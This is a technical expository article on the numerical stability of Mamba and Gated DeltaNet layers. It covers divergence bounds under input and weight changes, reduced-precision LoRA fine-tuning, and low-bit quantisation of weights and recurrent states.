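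a_t = exp(−λΔ_t),  c_t = B_tu_t/λ.

Each step replaces the state with a weighted average of its old value, with weight a_t, and c_t, with weight 1 − a_t. We call c_t the equilibrium because the state would approach it if the input stopped changing.

Mamba computes the timescale by applying the softplus function, which is always positive, to a linear projection z_t called the pre-activation: Δ_t = log(1 + exp(z_t)). With λ = 1, a pre-activation of −6.9 gives a timescale of 0.001, and the cell keeps 99.9% of its old state. A pre-activation of 5 gives a timescale of about 5, and the cell keeps 0.7%.

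### Why the state stays bounded

Suppose that |c_t| ≤ M at every step and that the initial state lies between −M and M. Then every later state also lies between −M and M, whatever the timescales, because each state is a weighted average of the previous state and c_t. In the recurrence x_t = a·x_{t−1} + u_t, by contrast, a constant input of 1 drives the state toward 1/(1 − a).

Layer normalisation allows M to be computed from the weights alone. It subtracts the mean of its d inputs and divides by their standard deviation, so before rescaling no output can exceed √(d−1) in absolute value, whatever the input. For d = 64 the limit is 7.9. Humphries and Midgley extend these limits to the later stages with interval arithmetic, which computes each quantity's range from the ranges of its inputs. This gives ranges for B_t, u_t and z_t, and therefore a value of M for each cell.

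The result depends on a_t appearing in both terms of the average. A method that bounds the transition factor and the input term separately has to combine the slowest decay with the largest input weight, although the two belong to different timescales. In a trained model with timescales between 0.001 and 0.1, bounding them separately gave a bound on the state of about 95 times M.

A system whose transition matrix varies can be unstable even when each matrix is stable on its own. Take the matrix P = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and its transpose. Applying either one repeatedly eventually shrinks every state, but alternating them multiplies some states by about 4.5 every two steps. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn of this danger in *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* and prove that the selective scan avoids it. Because A is fixed, the scan samples a single stable continuous-time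 system at unequal intervals, and bounded inputs give bounded outputs.

A bounded state can still be sensitive to small changes. Halloran and colleagues' result on Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast nearby states separate, does not rule this out because, as Humphries and Midgley point out, it holds Δ_t, B_t and C_t at their original values.

### Additive changes in the timescale

Consider an original run with timescales Δ_t and equilibria c_t, and a perturbed run with Δ̃_t and c̃_t. Let d_t = h_t − h̃_t be the difference between their states. Adding and subtracting a_t·h̃_{t−1} and (1 − a_t)·c̃_t gives

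d_t = a_t·d_{t−1} + (1 − a_t)(c_t − c̃_t) + (a_t − ã_t)(h̃_{t−1} − c̃_t).

The last term comes from the changed timescale. Its second factor is at most 2M, so our bound on the term depends on how well we can bound a_t − ã_t.

Cao and colleagues study changed inputs and limit the additive change in the timescale, |Δ_t − Δ̃_t|. If this change never exceeds η_Δ, then |a_t − ã_t| ≤ λη_Δ, and each step adds up to 2Mλη_Δ to the gap between the states. How fast this error decays depends on later timescales. These may be close to zero, in which case the error barely decays, so the bound grows linearly with the sequence length. With λ = M = 1 and timescale changes of up to 0.001, the bound rises by 0.002 per step and reaches 2 after 1,000 steps. It is then useless, because two states between −1 and 1 can never differ by more than 2.

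The actual gap can grow with the number of steps, as the bound does. Suppose both runs start at −1 with an equilibrium of 1, and the original timescale is so close to zero that its state hardly moves. If the perturbed timescale is 0.001, the gap after n steps is nearly 2(1 − exp(−0.001n)). After 100 steps the gap is 0.19 and the bound is 0.20. On long sequences the gap approaches 2. An additive limit alone therefore allows a gap of almost 2M, however small η_Δ is.

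A floor, Δ_lo, prevents this. If every timescale is at least Δ_lo, each step multiplies old errors by at most exp(−λΔ_lo), and the contribution of the changed timescales levels off at

2Mλη_Δ/(exp(λΔ_lo) − 1).

Humphries and Midgley derive this form, which is slightly sharper than the one they attribute to Cao and colleagues. For a small floor Δ_lo, it is close to 2Mη_Δ/Δ_lo. In the example, it is 0.019 for a floor of 0.1, about 2 for a floor of 0.001, and 2 × 10¹⁸ for a floor of 10⁻²¹. Softplus can output values arbitrarily close to zero, so the time step has a positive floor only if the pre-activations have a lower limit.

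A floor also supplies the decay factor in a theorem by Tang, Ildiz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks*. Their models predict the next output of an unknown dynamical system from its past outputs. The theorem changes the noise in that system at one moment and bounds the resulting change in the loss k steps later by a constant times

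k⁵·max(α, σ)^k.

Here σ < 1 is the decay factor of the observed system and α = exp(−λΔ_lo), with λ the slowest decay rate in the model and Δ_lo the smallest timescale that the bounded noise permits. The factor k⁵ delays the decay. In the experiments, the largest eigenvalue of each observed system had magnitude 0.95, so σ is at least 0.95 and the bound rises for the first 97 steps, which is longer than the 50-step trajectories.

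The theorem does not cover changed weights, but α can serve as the factor a in the discrete bound, which then levels off at L_θ·ε/(1 − α).

### The same change on a logarithmic scale

Humphries and Midgley remove the need for a floor by limiting the relative change in the timescale. Their theorem, which is also about changed inputs, uses three constants:

- ρ is the largest value of |log Δ_t − log Δ̃_t| over the sequence.
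- η is the largest value of |c_t − c̃_t|.
- M is a limit on |c̃_t| and on the perturbed run's initial state.

The key step is the inequality that already appeared for the Linear Recurrent Unit. If x > 0 and x̃ = x·e^s, then

|e^(−x) − e^(−x̃)| ≤ |e^s − 1|·(1 − e^(−x)).

To prove it, let m(y) = (1 − e^(−y))/y. This is the slope of the line from the origin to the curve 1 − e^(−y), and it falls as y grows because the curve bends downwards. If s ≥ 0, then m(x̃) ≤ m(x), so

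e^(−x) − e^(−x̃) = x̃·m(x̃) − x·m(x) ≤ (x̃ − x)·m(x) = (e^s − 1)(1 − e^(−x)).

If s < 0, then m(x̃) ≥ m(x), and the same steps with the signs reversed give (1 − e^s)(1 − e^(−x)).

Setting x = λΔ_t gives |a_t − ã_t| ≤ (e^ρ − 1)(1 − a_t), so the error in the transition factor a_t is close to zero when λΔ_t is close to zero. Limiting the additive change in λΔ_t doesn't guarantee this. At λΔ_t = 0.0001, changing λΔ_t by 0.01 moves the transition factor by about 100 times the input weight 1 − a_t, while changing log Δ_t by 0.1 moves it by at most 0.105 times that weight.

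Inserting the inequality into the recursion for d_t gives

|d_t| ≤ a_t·|d_{t−1}| + (1 − a_t)·E,  E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the previous gap and E, so two runs that start from the same state never move further apart than E, however long the sequence. This holds even when the timescales are small, because a step that keeps most of the previous gap also adds only a small fraction of E.

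The theorem is an instance of the logarithmic-norm bound in a different time variable. If we measure time by the sum of the timescales so far, the cell obeys h' = −λ(h − c), whose logarithmic norm is −λ. The perturbed run divides this time into steps of different lengths, so we stretch or shrink each step to match the one in the original run. The changed inputs then add an error of at most λE per unit of time, so the bound L_θ·ε/|μ| becomes λE/λ = E.

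Humphries and Midgley also show that the constant is close to the best possible. They let c̃_t alternate between M and −M and make the perturbed timescale shorter than the original by a factor e^ρ at the positive steps and longer by the same factor at the negative ones. With very small timescales, the original state settles near M·tanh(ρ/2) and the perturbed state near −M·tanh(ρ/2). Adding a constant shift η to the original equilibria brings the gap arbitrarily close to

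η + 2M·tanh(ρ/2).

For η = 0, the bound is e^ρ + 1 times this value, a factor of about 2 when the changes are small. A numerical search over sequences of up to 1,000 steps found no larger gap, but there is no proof that none exists. When ρ is above log 2 (about 0.69), the bound is weaker than 2M + η, which always holds.

### From changed inputs to changed weights

The theorem's conditions involve only the timescales and equilibria of two runs. The theorem therefore also applies to runs of two models with different weights on the same input, once we know ρ, η and M. The following extension is not in Humphries and Midgley's paper.

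The time-step projection is the last set of weights before z_t. Changing it alters Δ_t but not B_t or u_t, so η = 0. The derivative of log(softplus(z)) is sigmoid(z)/softplus(z), which lies between 0 and 1, so log Δ_t changes by no more than z_t does. If the new weights move z_t by at most 0.01, then ρ ≤ 0.01, and with M = 1 the gap stays below about 0.0201 at every sequence length.

This gives a tolerance for the weights themselves. Suppose the projection of one channel multiplies four numbers, none above 10 in absolute value, by four weights. Changing each weight by at most 0.00025 then moves z_t by at most 0.01. Rounding the weights to an 8-bit grid from −1 to 1 changes each by up to 0.0039 and moves z_t by up to 0.157, so the bound on the change in the state is 0.34. A change that large would be substantial for a state between −1 and 1, but the state cannot grow without limit, unlike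 in the earlier example where rounding changed a transition factor from 0.999 to 1.

The bound is somewhat loose when the change has the same effect at every step. Suppose the change multiplies every timescale by e^0.01, as a shift in the projection's bias nearly does when all pre-activations are far below zero. The worst input holds the state at −1 for a long time and then switches the equilibrium to 1. The gap peaks at 0.0074 after about one memory length, then closes because both models approach the same equilibrium. The gap can reach the lower bound of about 0.01 only if the change lengthens some timescales and shortens others, depending on the input.

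A change in the decay rate λ has two effects. Mamba stores log λ, so adding s to this weight multiplies λΔ_t by e^s, exactly as a change in the timescale would, and this adds |s| to ρ. It also multiplies the equilibrium B_tu_t/λ by e^(−s), which adds up to M(e^|s| − 1) to η. The total bound for this change alone is 3M(e^|s| − 1), or 0.030 for s = 0.01 and M = 1. A constant input produces a gap of about 0.01.

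M only has to hold for one of the two models, because the recursion for d_t can also be written with the two runs exchanged, just as the general parameter bound can. A value of M computed for the original weights is therefore enough.

The table lists what each group of weights contributes. Here ζ is the largest change in z_t, and δB_t and δu_t are the changes in B_t and u_t.

| Changed weights | Contribution to ρ | Contribution to η | Further terms |
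|---|---|---|---|
| Time-step projection | ζ | 0 | None |
| log λ, by s | \|s\| | M(e^\|s\| − 1) | None |
| Projection for B_t | 0 | largest \|δB_t·u_t\|/λ | None |
| Projection for C_t | 0 | 0 | Change in C_t times the state |
| Normalisation, input projection, convolution | ζ caused by δu_t | change in B_tu_t/λ caused by δu_t and δB_t | Changes in C_t and, except for the convolution, the gate |

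Weights in the last row take the most work to analyze, because u_t affects every quantity in the scan. Humphries and Midgley give the constants for each stage when the block's input changes. For changed weights, we add the error the new weights create at their own stage and carry it through the later stages with the same constants. A change in an earlier block reaches this one as a changed input, so bounding its effect also requires a rule for composing layers.

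All of this assumes zero-order hold. Under the exponential-Euler rule of the released code, each update is still a weighted average, but with the equilibrium multiplied by

Ψ(λΔ_t) = λΔ_t/(1 − exp(−λΔ_t)),

which grows without limit as the timescale grows. The theorem then needs an upper limit on the timescale, though still no floor. If G is the largest value of Ψ, M a limit on |B_tu_t|/λ and η the change in that quantity, two runs from a zero state stay within Gη + 3GM(e^ρ − 1) of each other. The factor is 3 because a changed timescale now moves the equilibrium too. For λΔ_t ≤ 1, G is 1.58, and the earlier change of 0.01 in the pre-activation gives a bound of 0.048 instead of 0.020.

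### A gradient bound that needs a floor

Piaseczny, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models*, prove a theorem directly about the weights. They study federated learning, in which several clients train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the results. For this they need a bound on the loss gradient that holds at every sequence length.

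Their layer has D channels and N state variables per channel, and it uses the update rule of the released code. They assume that every decay rate is at least γ and every timescale at least δ, so no transition factor exceeds r = exp(−γδ). If inputs have norm at most L_x and the loss has Lipschitz constant L_ℓ in the output, the gradient with respect to all weights has norm at most

L_ℓL_x·(K_BK_Δ√(ND) + ‖W_C‖·K_W)/(1 − r),

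where

K_Δ = ‖W_Δ‖L_x + √D·log 2,  K_B = ‖W_B‖L_x²,

K_W = ND·K_BK_Δ·(K_Δ + √D·‖A‖L_x)·r/(1 − r) + L_x²√N·K_Δ + L_x√D·K_B.

The projections W_Δ, W_B and W_C produce the timescale, B_t and C_t, respectively. The sequence length does not appear in the bound, but K_W contains another factor of 1/(1 − r), so the bound grows with the square of the longest permitted memory.

The formula above is a first-order sensitivity, so a bound for a finite weight change has to cover the whole line from the old weights to the new ones. Both stability conditions are linear inequalities in the weights, so if they hold at the old and new weights, they hold everywhere between them. The change in the loss is then at most the size of the weight change times the formula above, with each norm replaced by the larger of its values at the old and new weights.

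The researchers tested the formula on 72 synthetic datasets, each produced by a fixed one-layer model with a different combination of D, N and r. In 1.3 million comparisons, the measured gradient never exceeded 0.1% of the bound. With constants fitted to the data, it was at most 0.83% of the bound. As r approached 1, the bound grew roughly as (1 − r)^(−1.8), whereas the measured gradient grew only as (1 − r)^(−0.5). The sequences had 64 steps, too few to show the full sensitivity of a model with a memory of 1,000 steps. Longer sequences might narrow the difference.

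One measurement matches what we would expect from linear layers. The projections for B_t and C_t accounted for 86% of the squared gradient at r = 0.3, while the decay rates in A accounted for 85% at r = 0.999.

Much of the looseness comes from bounding decay and input separately. Suppose a layer has one channel and one state variable, inputs of at most 1, L_ℓ = 1, a time-step weight of 6.9, and a decay rate and projections for B_t and C_t all equal to 1. Its floor is 0.001, and the formula gives about 64 million. Dividing the log-scale bound for the released update rule by the size of the weight change also bounds the derivatives. Here G is 6.9, so the derivatives with respect to the time-step weight and the decay rate are at most 3G, or 21, and the other two are at most 6.9. The norm of the gradient is therefore at most 31. This comparison is not in either paper and covers only a single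 cell, but it suggests that a gradient bound may not need the floor.

### Certificates for two small models

Humphries and Midgley measured their bound on limit order book data, the stream of changes to the outstanding buy and sell orders for a security. They used one trading day of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 stock index. A model with two Mamba blocks used windows of 100 updates to predict the price change over the next 100. They trained it once with timescales restricted to between 0.001 and 0.1 and once with the usual softplus.

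A certificate for each block bounds how far the output can move when the normalised input changes. The table gives these bounds as slopes, the output change per unit of input change. The two versions differ only in how they bound the effect of the changed timescale.

| Model and block | Log-scale slope, any length | Additive slope at 5,000 steps | Additive slope with floor, any length |
|---|---|---|---|
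| Restricted, first | 9.3 × 10⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁹ | 2.2 × 10⁸ |
| Restricted, second | 6.1 × 10⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁸ |
| Softplus, first | 1.9 × 10⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹¹ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Softplus, second | 1.5 × 10⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 4.1 × 10²² |

When timescales are restricted, the additive certificate is tighter than the log-scale one for about the first 8 steps. It then grows linearly until the floor caps it at 22 or 23 times the log-scale value. That ratio depends mostly on the range of timescales the researchers chose. If timescales can vary by a factor of 100, the ratio cannot exceed 25.8 in cells like those of the trained model.

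With softplus, the additive certificate is looser at every length. Interval arithmetic allows pre-activations as low as about −48, which puts the floor on Δ_t at softplus(−48), or about 10⁻²¹. Up to 5,000 steps, this floor changes the additive certificate by less than 1%. The method also takes the largest absolute change in Δ_t, which happens at large timescales, and lets it accumulate as if the timescales were tiny, although the two cannot occur together.

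The log-scale certificates are still far larger than the measured slopes. Humphries and Midgley used gradient-based attacks to search for the most damaging small input changes, and their certificates were between 3.1 × 10⁵ and 3.2 × 10⁶ times the largest slope that the attacks found. An attack may miss the worst case, so these ratios are upper estimates of how loose the certificates are. Lengthening the sequence from 10 to 5,000 steps raised the slopes found by the attacks by a factor of only 1.4 to 7.3, partly because the attacks then had more positions to search.

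To find where the bound was loose, the researchers compared the certified change after each stage with the largest change that random perturbations produced there. In the first block of the restricted model, the ratio of certified to observed change was 8 for the scan input u_t, 537 for the equilibrium, 15,400 for the state, 324,000 for the scan's output and 46.5 million for the block's output. The last ratio is higher than the one measured with attacks because random perturbations are weaker. In every block, the gate and the final projection together contributed the largest factor, 98 to 147, while the scan contributed 18 to 39. A better theorem about the recurrence could therefore remove only a small part of the excess.

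At each stage, the certificate assumes that all inputs take their worst values at once. The readout sums 16 state variables per channel and the final projection sums 128 channels, and the certificate assumes every error in these sums has the largest possible size and the most harmful sign. On a real input, the errors partly cancel, and many of the extreme values cannot occur together.

The bound becomes much tighter around one known input. The researchers ran the model on that input and used its actual timescales and states in place of the ranges. For input changes of up to 0.0001, the resulting bound was at most 12.7 times the attack slope. In the scan, the bound tightens because the actual distance between h_{t−1} and c_t replaces 2M. When the input has been steady for a while, this distance is close to zero, so a change in the timescale has almost no effect.

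The logarithmic scale hardly matters in this local bound, because once Δ_t is known, a limit on its relative change gives a limit on its absolute change and vice versa. Removing the log-scale limit changed the result by at most 0.034%. For changed weights, the same approach would give a bound for each sequence in a test set, but not for other sequences.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem requires real transition factors between 0 and 1. It does not cover Mamba-3, whose complex factors rotate the state as well as shrink it, because a rotation is not a weighted average. The certificates also start from the normalised input. Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation, so it can be extremely sensitive when the input's entries are nearly equal. In the restricted model, it amplified small changes by a factor of at most 3.9 on real data but about 653 at a constant input. A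 certificate for the raw input would have to allow for the larger factor.

Finally, the proofs assume exact arithmetic. A scan in 32-bit numbers makes a small rounding error at every step, and up to about 1,100 of these errors can accumulate in the slowest cell of the restricted model. For input changes of one millionth, the accumulated errors of the two runs could exceed the certified change in the state in about half of the cells. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the model's slowest transition factor of about 0.9991 rounds to 1, and the limit M on the state no longer holds.

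## Fine-tuning Mamba in reduced precision

Few engineers fine-tune a large language model entirely in 32-bit arithmetic, and many train only a small addition to its weights. In a recurrent layer, both shortcuts affect every step. Halloran and colleagues tested how well Mamba tolerates them, in a paper first posted in 2024 and published in 2025. They report that Mamba models stay closer to their full-precision counterparts than Transformers, the attention-based architecture behind most large language models, do to theirs. They explain this with a theorem about Lyapunov exponents, but the theorem doesn't cover changes to the weights, and the measurements favour Mamba less clearly than the paper claims.

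### Two sources of change

Mixed-precision training does most of its arithmetic in a 16-bit format, usually FP16 or bfloat16 (BF16), and the rest in 32-bit FP32. FP16 keeps 11 significant binary digits, so rounding normally changes a number by at most 0.05%. BF16 keeps only 8, which allows errors of up to 0.4%, but it covers a much wider range of magnitudes.

The optimiser adds each update to a 32-bit copy of the weights because BF16 would round small updates away. BF16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.000001 to a BF16 weight of that size would leave it unchanged. Mixed precision still rounds u_t, Δ_t, B_t and C_t each time the model runs, and rounded gradients lead to different final weights.

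Parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of new ones. The leading method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes as replacing a weight matrix W with

W + γPQ,

where P and Q are thin matrices and γ is a constant. If W has 80 rows and 1,536 columns, a LoRA change of rank 8 has 12,928 trainable numbers instead of 122,880. The rank restricts the directions of the change, not its size. In the operator norm, its size ε is at most |γ|·‖P‖·‖Q‖.

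In a Mamba block, the shared projection from u_t that feeds Δ_t, B_t and C_t is an important target for LoRA. The matrix Q compresses u_t to a few numbers, and P uses them to change all three quantities, so they cannot change independently. Halloran and colleagues prove a form of this dependence and argue that it acts as regularisation. They fine-tuned five Mamba-2 models to test which layer to adapt. Adapting the layer that produces the time-varying quantities beat adapting the block's other linear layer on 29 of the 35 scores in their table, although they report 32 in the text. The evidence for regularisation is weaker, because in the two largest models adapting that layer alone beat adapting both layers on only 8 of 14 scores.

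### The maximal Lyapunov exponent

The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average rate at which a tiny displacement of the state grows or shrinks. Let J_t = ∂x_t/∂x_{t−1} be the derivative of one step with respect to the previous state. The exponent is

Λ = lim (1/T)·log‖J_T ··· J_2·J_1‖ as T goes to infinity.

After N steps, a displacement of size δ has grown or shrunk to roughly δ·exp(ΛN). If Λ is positive, nearby states separate exponentially.

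For Mamba, J_t is the diagonal matrix of transition factors, because neither the factors nor the input term depends on the layer's own state. In a cell with decay rate λ, the product of the factors over T steps is exp(−λ(Δ_1 + … + Δ_T)). The cell's exponent is therefore −λ times the average timescale, so it cannot be positive. For example, with λ = 1 and a constant timescale of 0.001, the exponent is −0.001. The layer's maximal exponent is the largest of its cells' exponents.

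A second theorem extends the result to the output by multiplying the displacement by C_t. This adds no exponential growth as long as C_t stays bounded.

A stronger result holds for a displaced state. The displacement never grows at any step, because every transition factor is at most 1. But the paper is wrong to state that nearby trajectories always converge to the same fixed point or cycle when the exponent is zero or negative. Suppose λ = 1 and the timescales are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Their average tends to zero, so the exponent is zero. But their sum is only about 1.64, so any displacement shrinks towards about 19% of its initial size rather than to zero.

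The table compares the theorem's assumptions with what happens in practice.

| Quantity | In the theorem | With 16-bit arithmetic | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous state | Displaced once | Differs at every step | Differs at every step |
| Input u_t | Displaced once | Differs at every step | Differs if earlier weights change |
| Δ_t, B_t, C_t | Held at original values | Differ at every step | Differ if their projection or u_t changes |
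| A | Held at original value | Changes if stored in 16 bits | Unchanged |

Holding Δ_t, B_t and C_t fixed is exact when only the state within one layer is perturbed, but not when the input is perturbed, because Mamba computes all three from that input. Halloran and colleagues list Δ_t among the quantities that mixed precision alters, but in their proof they differentiate only with respect to the state.

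### Rounding the pretrained models

Two experiments in the October 2024 version of the paper measure how far models diverge from full precision. The first changed only the number format of pretrained models. The researchers tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with zero, one, three or five worked examples in the prompt. They defined divergence as the absolute difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between a model and its FP32 original, averaged over the four prompt types.

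The closest comparison is with Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same text as Mamba.

| Mamba / Pythia size | Mamba, FP16 | Pythia, FP16 | Mamba, BF16 | Pythia, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130M / 160M | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| 370M / 410M | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 790M / 1B | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.17 | 0.11 |

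The average BF16 divergence is 0.48 for Mamba and 0.41 for Pythia, and the paper calls the two families similar. But most of Pythia's average comes from its smallest model. Without the smallest model in each family, the averages are 0.59 for Mamba and 0.15 for Pythia, about a fourfold difference. Two other Transformers, OLMo and Phi-1.5, had BF16 divergences of 0.13 and 1.05.

The choice of format had a more consistent effect than the architecture. BF16 produced a larger divergence than FP16 in 11 of the 12 models. The researchers report the same trends for Mamba-2.

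### Fine-tuning with adapters

The second experiment is the basis for the claim that Mamba is more stable. Halloran and colleagues fine-tuned the three smallest Mamba models on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, for three passes with sequences of up to 512 tokens. They did the same with the three smallest Pythia models and with the 270- and 450-million-parameter models from OpenELM, another Transformer family. They used two LoRA settings, one adapting every linear layer and the other only a subset. For Mamba, the subset was the embeddings, the block's input and output projections, and the shared projection described above.

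The reference was the same model after full fine-tuning in FP32. Each run used one 24 GB GPU, and each model kept the same batch size across formats. For Mamba and Pythia, learning rates ranged from 0.000001 to 0.00005 and LoRA ranks from 8 to 32.

The next table gives the average divergences after fine-tuning. The rows for pretrained models, calculated from the first experiment, cover the same three sizes.

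| Format and stage | Mamba | Pythia | OpenELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, pretrained | 0.10 | 0.15 | Not tested |
| FP16, fine-tuned | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| BF16, pretrained | 0.30 | 0.60 | Not tested |
| BF16, fine-tuned | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Mamba already had its advantage over Pythia at these sizes before fine-tuning, and that advantage came from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The paper also suggests that adapters can prevent Mamba's large divergences, but this experiment left out the only Mamba model with a divergence above 1. That model has 2.8 billion parameters, and its FP32 reference would not have fitted on the processor.

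The divergences of the fine-tuned models also mix two effects, because these models differ from their references in both number format and training method. Full fine-tuning and LoRA would produce different weights even in exact arithmetic. Comparing LoRA in FP32 with LoRA in BF16 would isolate the effect of the format. Repeating the FP32 run with another random seed would show how much the models diverge without a change of format.

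Accuracy is also a coarse measure of change in a model's outputs. MMLU has about 14,000 questions with four options each, and language models of this size often score close to the 25% expected from guessing. Suppose a guessing model changes about 600 of its answers at random. About as many answers go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so the expected divergence is only 0.1 percentage points. Two models with the same divergence could therefore have changed very different numbers of answers.

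The published claims became stronger over time. The first version, *Mamba State-Space Models Can Be Strong Downstream Learners* (2024), described the deviations in both inference and fine-tuning as "on par" with those of Transformers. The October version called Mamba significantly more stable under fine-tuning. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Halloran and colleagues call Mamba models "extremely stable", say that Transformers may diverge drastically, and attribute Mamba's robustness to its recurrent dynamics. All three versions rule out exponential growth of the deviations, which is compatible with Mamba being either on par with Transformers or more stable.

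### Why the theorem does not explain the result

The theorem gives no reason to expect Mamba to do better than a Transformer, even for the errors it covers. Transformers have no recurrent state in which errors could grow exponentially, as Halloran and colleagues note. The theorem rules out such growth in Mamba for these errors, which could explain similar results from the two models.

Changed weights and repeated rounding also add a new error at every step, and the theorem does not bound the size of these errors. The Lyapunov exponent depends only on the transition factors. If it is zero, the errors can add up linearly. Even if it is −0.001, equal errors can add up to about 400 times a single error over 512 tokens, and eventually to 1,000 times.

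Fine-tuning involves a second recurrence, in which each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. If two gradient-descent runs differ by a small δ in their weights, one update with learning rate r changes the difference to approximately (I − rH)·δ, plus any new gradient error, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Along a direction with curvature −1, a learning rate of 0.001 multiplies the difference by 1.001 per update, or by about 150 after 5,000 updates. The two runs' weights could separate in this way even in a layer where the influence of old tokens fades quickly.

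The experiments also do not test the theorem's main prediction, which concerns growth with sequence length. Prompts with five worked examples are much longer than prompts with none, but the reported averages combine them.

Other differences between the models could explain the measurements. The 16-bit Pythia runs used FlashAttention 2, a fast attention program that does not support FP32, so changing the format also changed the algorithm. Mamba's released scan code keeps its running state in 32-bit numbers even when its inputs have only 16 bits. BF16 would round any transition factor between about 0.998 and 1 up to 1, so the measured stability may come as much from the code as from the recurrence. OpenELM was also trained on different data from Mamba.

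### What would close the gap

A guarantee for changed weights requires a limit on how much the coefficients change as a result. If the size of the state is also limited, the log-scale bound for the selective layer applies, even if the Lyapunov exponent is zero.

Near a pre-activation of −6.9, BF16 numbers are 1/32 apart, so rounding shifts the pre-activation by at most 1/64. Under zero-order hold, this error alone moves the state by at most about 0.03M, where M is the limit on the state's size. In FP16, the bound is about 0.004M. Errors in B_t and u_t add further terms to both bounds.

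If a LoRA adapter acts directly on the weights that produce the pre-activation, it changes the pre-activation by at most |γ|·‖P‖·‖Q‖·‖u_t‖. We can compute this limit from the trained adapter and a bound on ‖u_t‖. This would bound the difference between the original and adapted models. Comparing two fine-tuned models instead requires the difference between their weight changes, which the usual training procedure does not limit.

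To find which coefficient matters, one could record Δ_t, B_t, C_t and u_t from both models on the same prompt, then run the scan in 32 bits with one model's sequences, swapping in the other's one at a time. The resulting state and output gaps could also show whether errors accumulate with sequence length.

### Evidence from other models

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published an independent replication of the comparison between Mamba and Transformers. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of State Space Models* reports that LoRA worked well on state-space models in its benchmark, while methods that train extra prompt vectors did not. The benchmark measured how well the models learn a task, not how far they drift from a full-precision counterpart.

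Transformers can be sensitive to the choice of format. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train rank-32 LoRA adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Transformer on mathematics problems. Training collapsed after about 600 steps in BF16 but stayed stable in FP16. A 14-billion-parameter model also improved much faster in FP16. These experiments included no Mamba model, so they do not show whether recurrence helps.

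An unreviewed forum post, *The Three Horsemen of Numerical Divergence in Hybrid Models*, reports evidence that recurrent states can themselves be a source of error. It measures how far predicted probabilities differ between training and inference code in a model that combines attention with recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet. At 1,000 tokens, keeping the recurrent states in FP32 instead of BF16 removed about a quarter of the divergence, as did keeping the final prediction layer in FP32. Doing both removed about 40%. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because Gated DeltaNet's transition matrices, unlike Mamba's, are not diagonal.

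## Low-bit weights and states in recurrent language models

Software that serves language models often stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of the 16 common in fine-tuning. Engineers would also like to shrink the state of recurrent models, because every conversation needs its own state and the software reads and rewrites it at every token. *DAMP* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the 32-bit states of one 35-billion-parameter model take up 80 GB at 256 simultaneous requests.

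The usual method divides the numbers into groups, stores a scale s for each group, and rounds each number to the nearest multiple of s. The scale is the largest absolute value in the group divided by 2^(b−1) − 1, where b is the number of bits. The rounding error is at most s/2, which is 1/254 of the group's largest absolute value at 8 bits, 1/62 at 6 bits and 1/14 at 4 bits. One very large number makes the rounding coarser for its whole group, so the choice of groups can matter as much as the number of bits.

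### Errors that reinforce and errors that cancel

Rounding the weights changes them once and biases every step, whereas rounding the state adds a new error at each step. In the scalar recurrence, both errors accumulate as d_t = a·d_{t−1} + η_t, where η_t is the error added at step t. The total error d_t depends on how the errors from different steps are related.

When a = 0.99, the total error approaches 100q if every error equals q. If the errors are instead independent with mean zero and standard deviation q, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the total approaches q/√(1 − a²), or about 7.1q.

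A wrong weight can produce errors of different signs at different steps. An error of δ in the input weight b adds δ·u_t at each step, which accumulates to 100δ for a constant input of 1 but only to about 7.1δ for uncorrelated inputs of unit variance.

Rounding errors in the state are not always independent either. Suppose the state is 49s, the input is zero and a is 0.99. The next state should be 48.51s, which rounds back to 49s. The rounded state stays at 49s forever, while the exact state decays to zero. The error therefore approaches 49s, close to the worst case of 50s, which is the sum of 100 errors of s/2.

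Stochastic rounding prevents this by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. In the example, 48.51s becomes 49s with probability 0.51 and 48s with probability 0.49. The accumulated error then has a standard deviation of at most 3.5s. However, a single error can be almost a full step s, compared with at most s/2 when rounding to the nearest value.

### Gated DeltaNet

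Most of the 2026 studies examine models with Gated DeltaNet layers. The state of such a layer is a matrix S that stores associations between keys and values. For each token, the layer computes a key k_t of length 1, a value v_t, a query q_t and two numbers between 0 and 1, the decay gate α_t and the write strength β_t. It then updates the state and reads its output:

S_t = (I − β_t·k_t·k_tᵀ)·α_t·S_{t−1} + β_t·k_t·v_tᵀ,  o_t = S_tᵀ·q_t.

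The decay gate first shrinks the whole state. The layer then removes a fraction β_t of the value the state holds for the key k_t and adds the same fraction of the new value. With β_t = 1, the new value replaces the old one completely. Mamba-2 also has a decay gate, but it adds new entries without removing old ones.

If two copies of the layer receive the same keys, values and gates, the difference E between their states follows

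E_t = (I − β_t·k_t·k_tᵀ)·α_t·E_{t−1} + η_t.

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *STEPQuant* that the matrix multiplying the old error has operator norm at most α_t, so an existing error never grows. Overwriting shrinks the error's component along the current key by a further factor of 1 − β_t but does not change perpendicular components. Overwriting does not improve a worst-case bound, because an error could be perpendicular to every later key.

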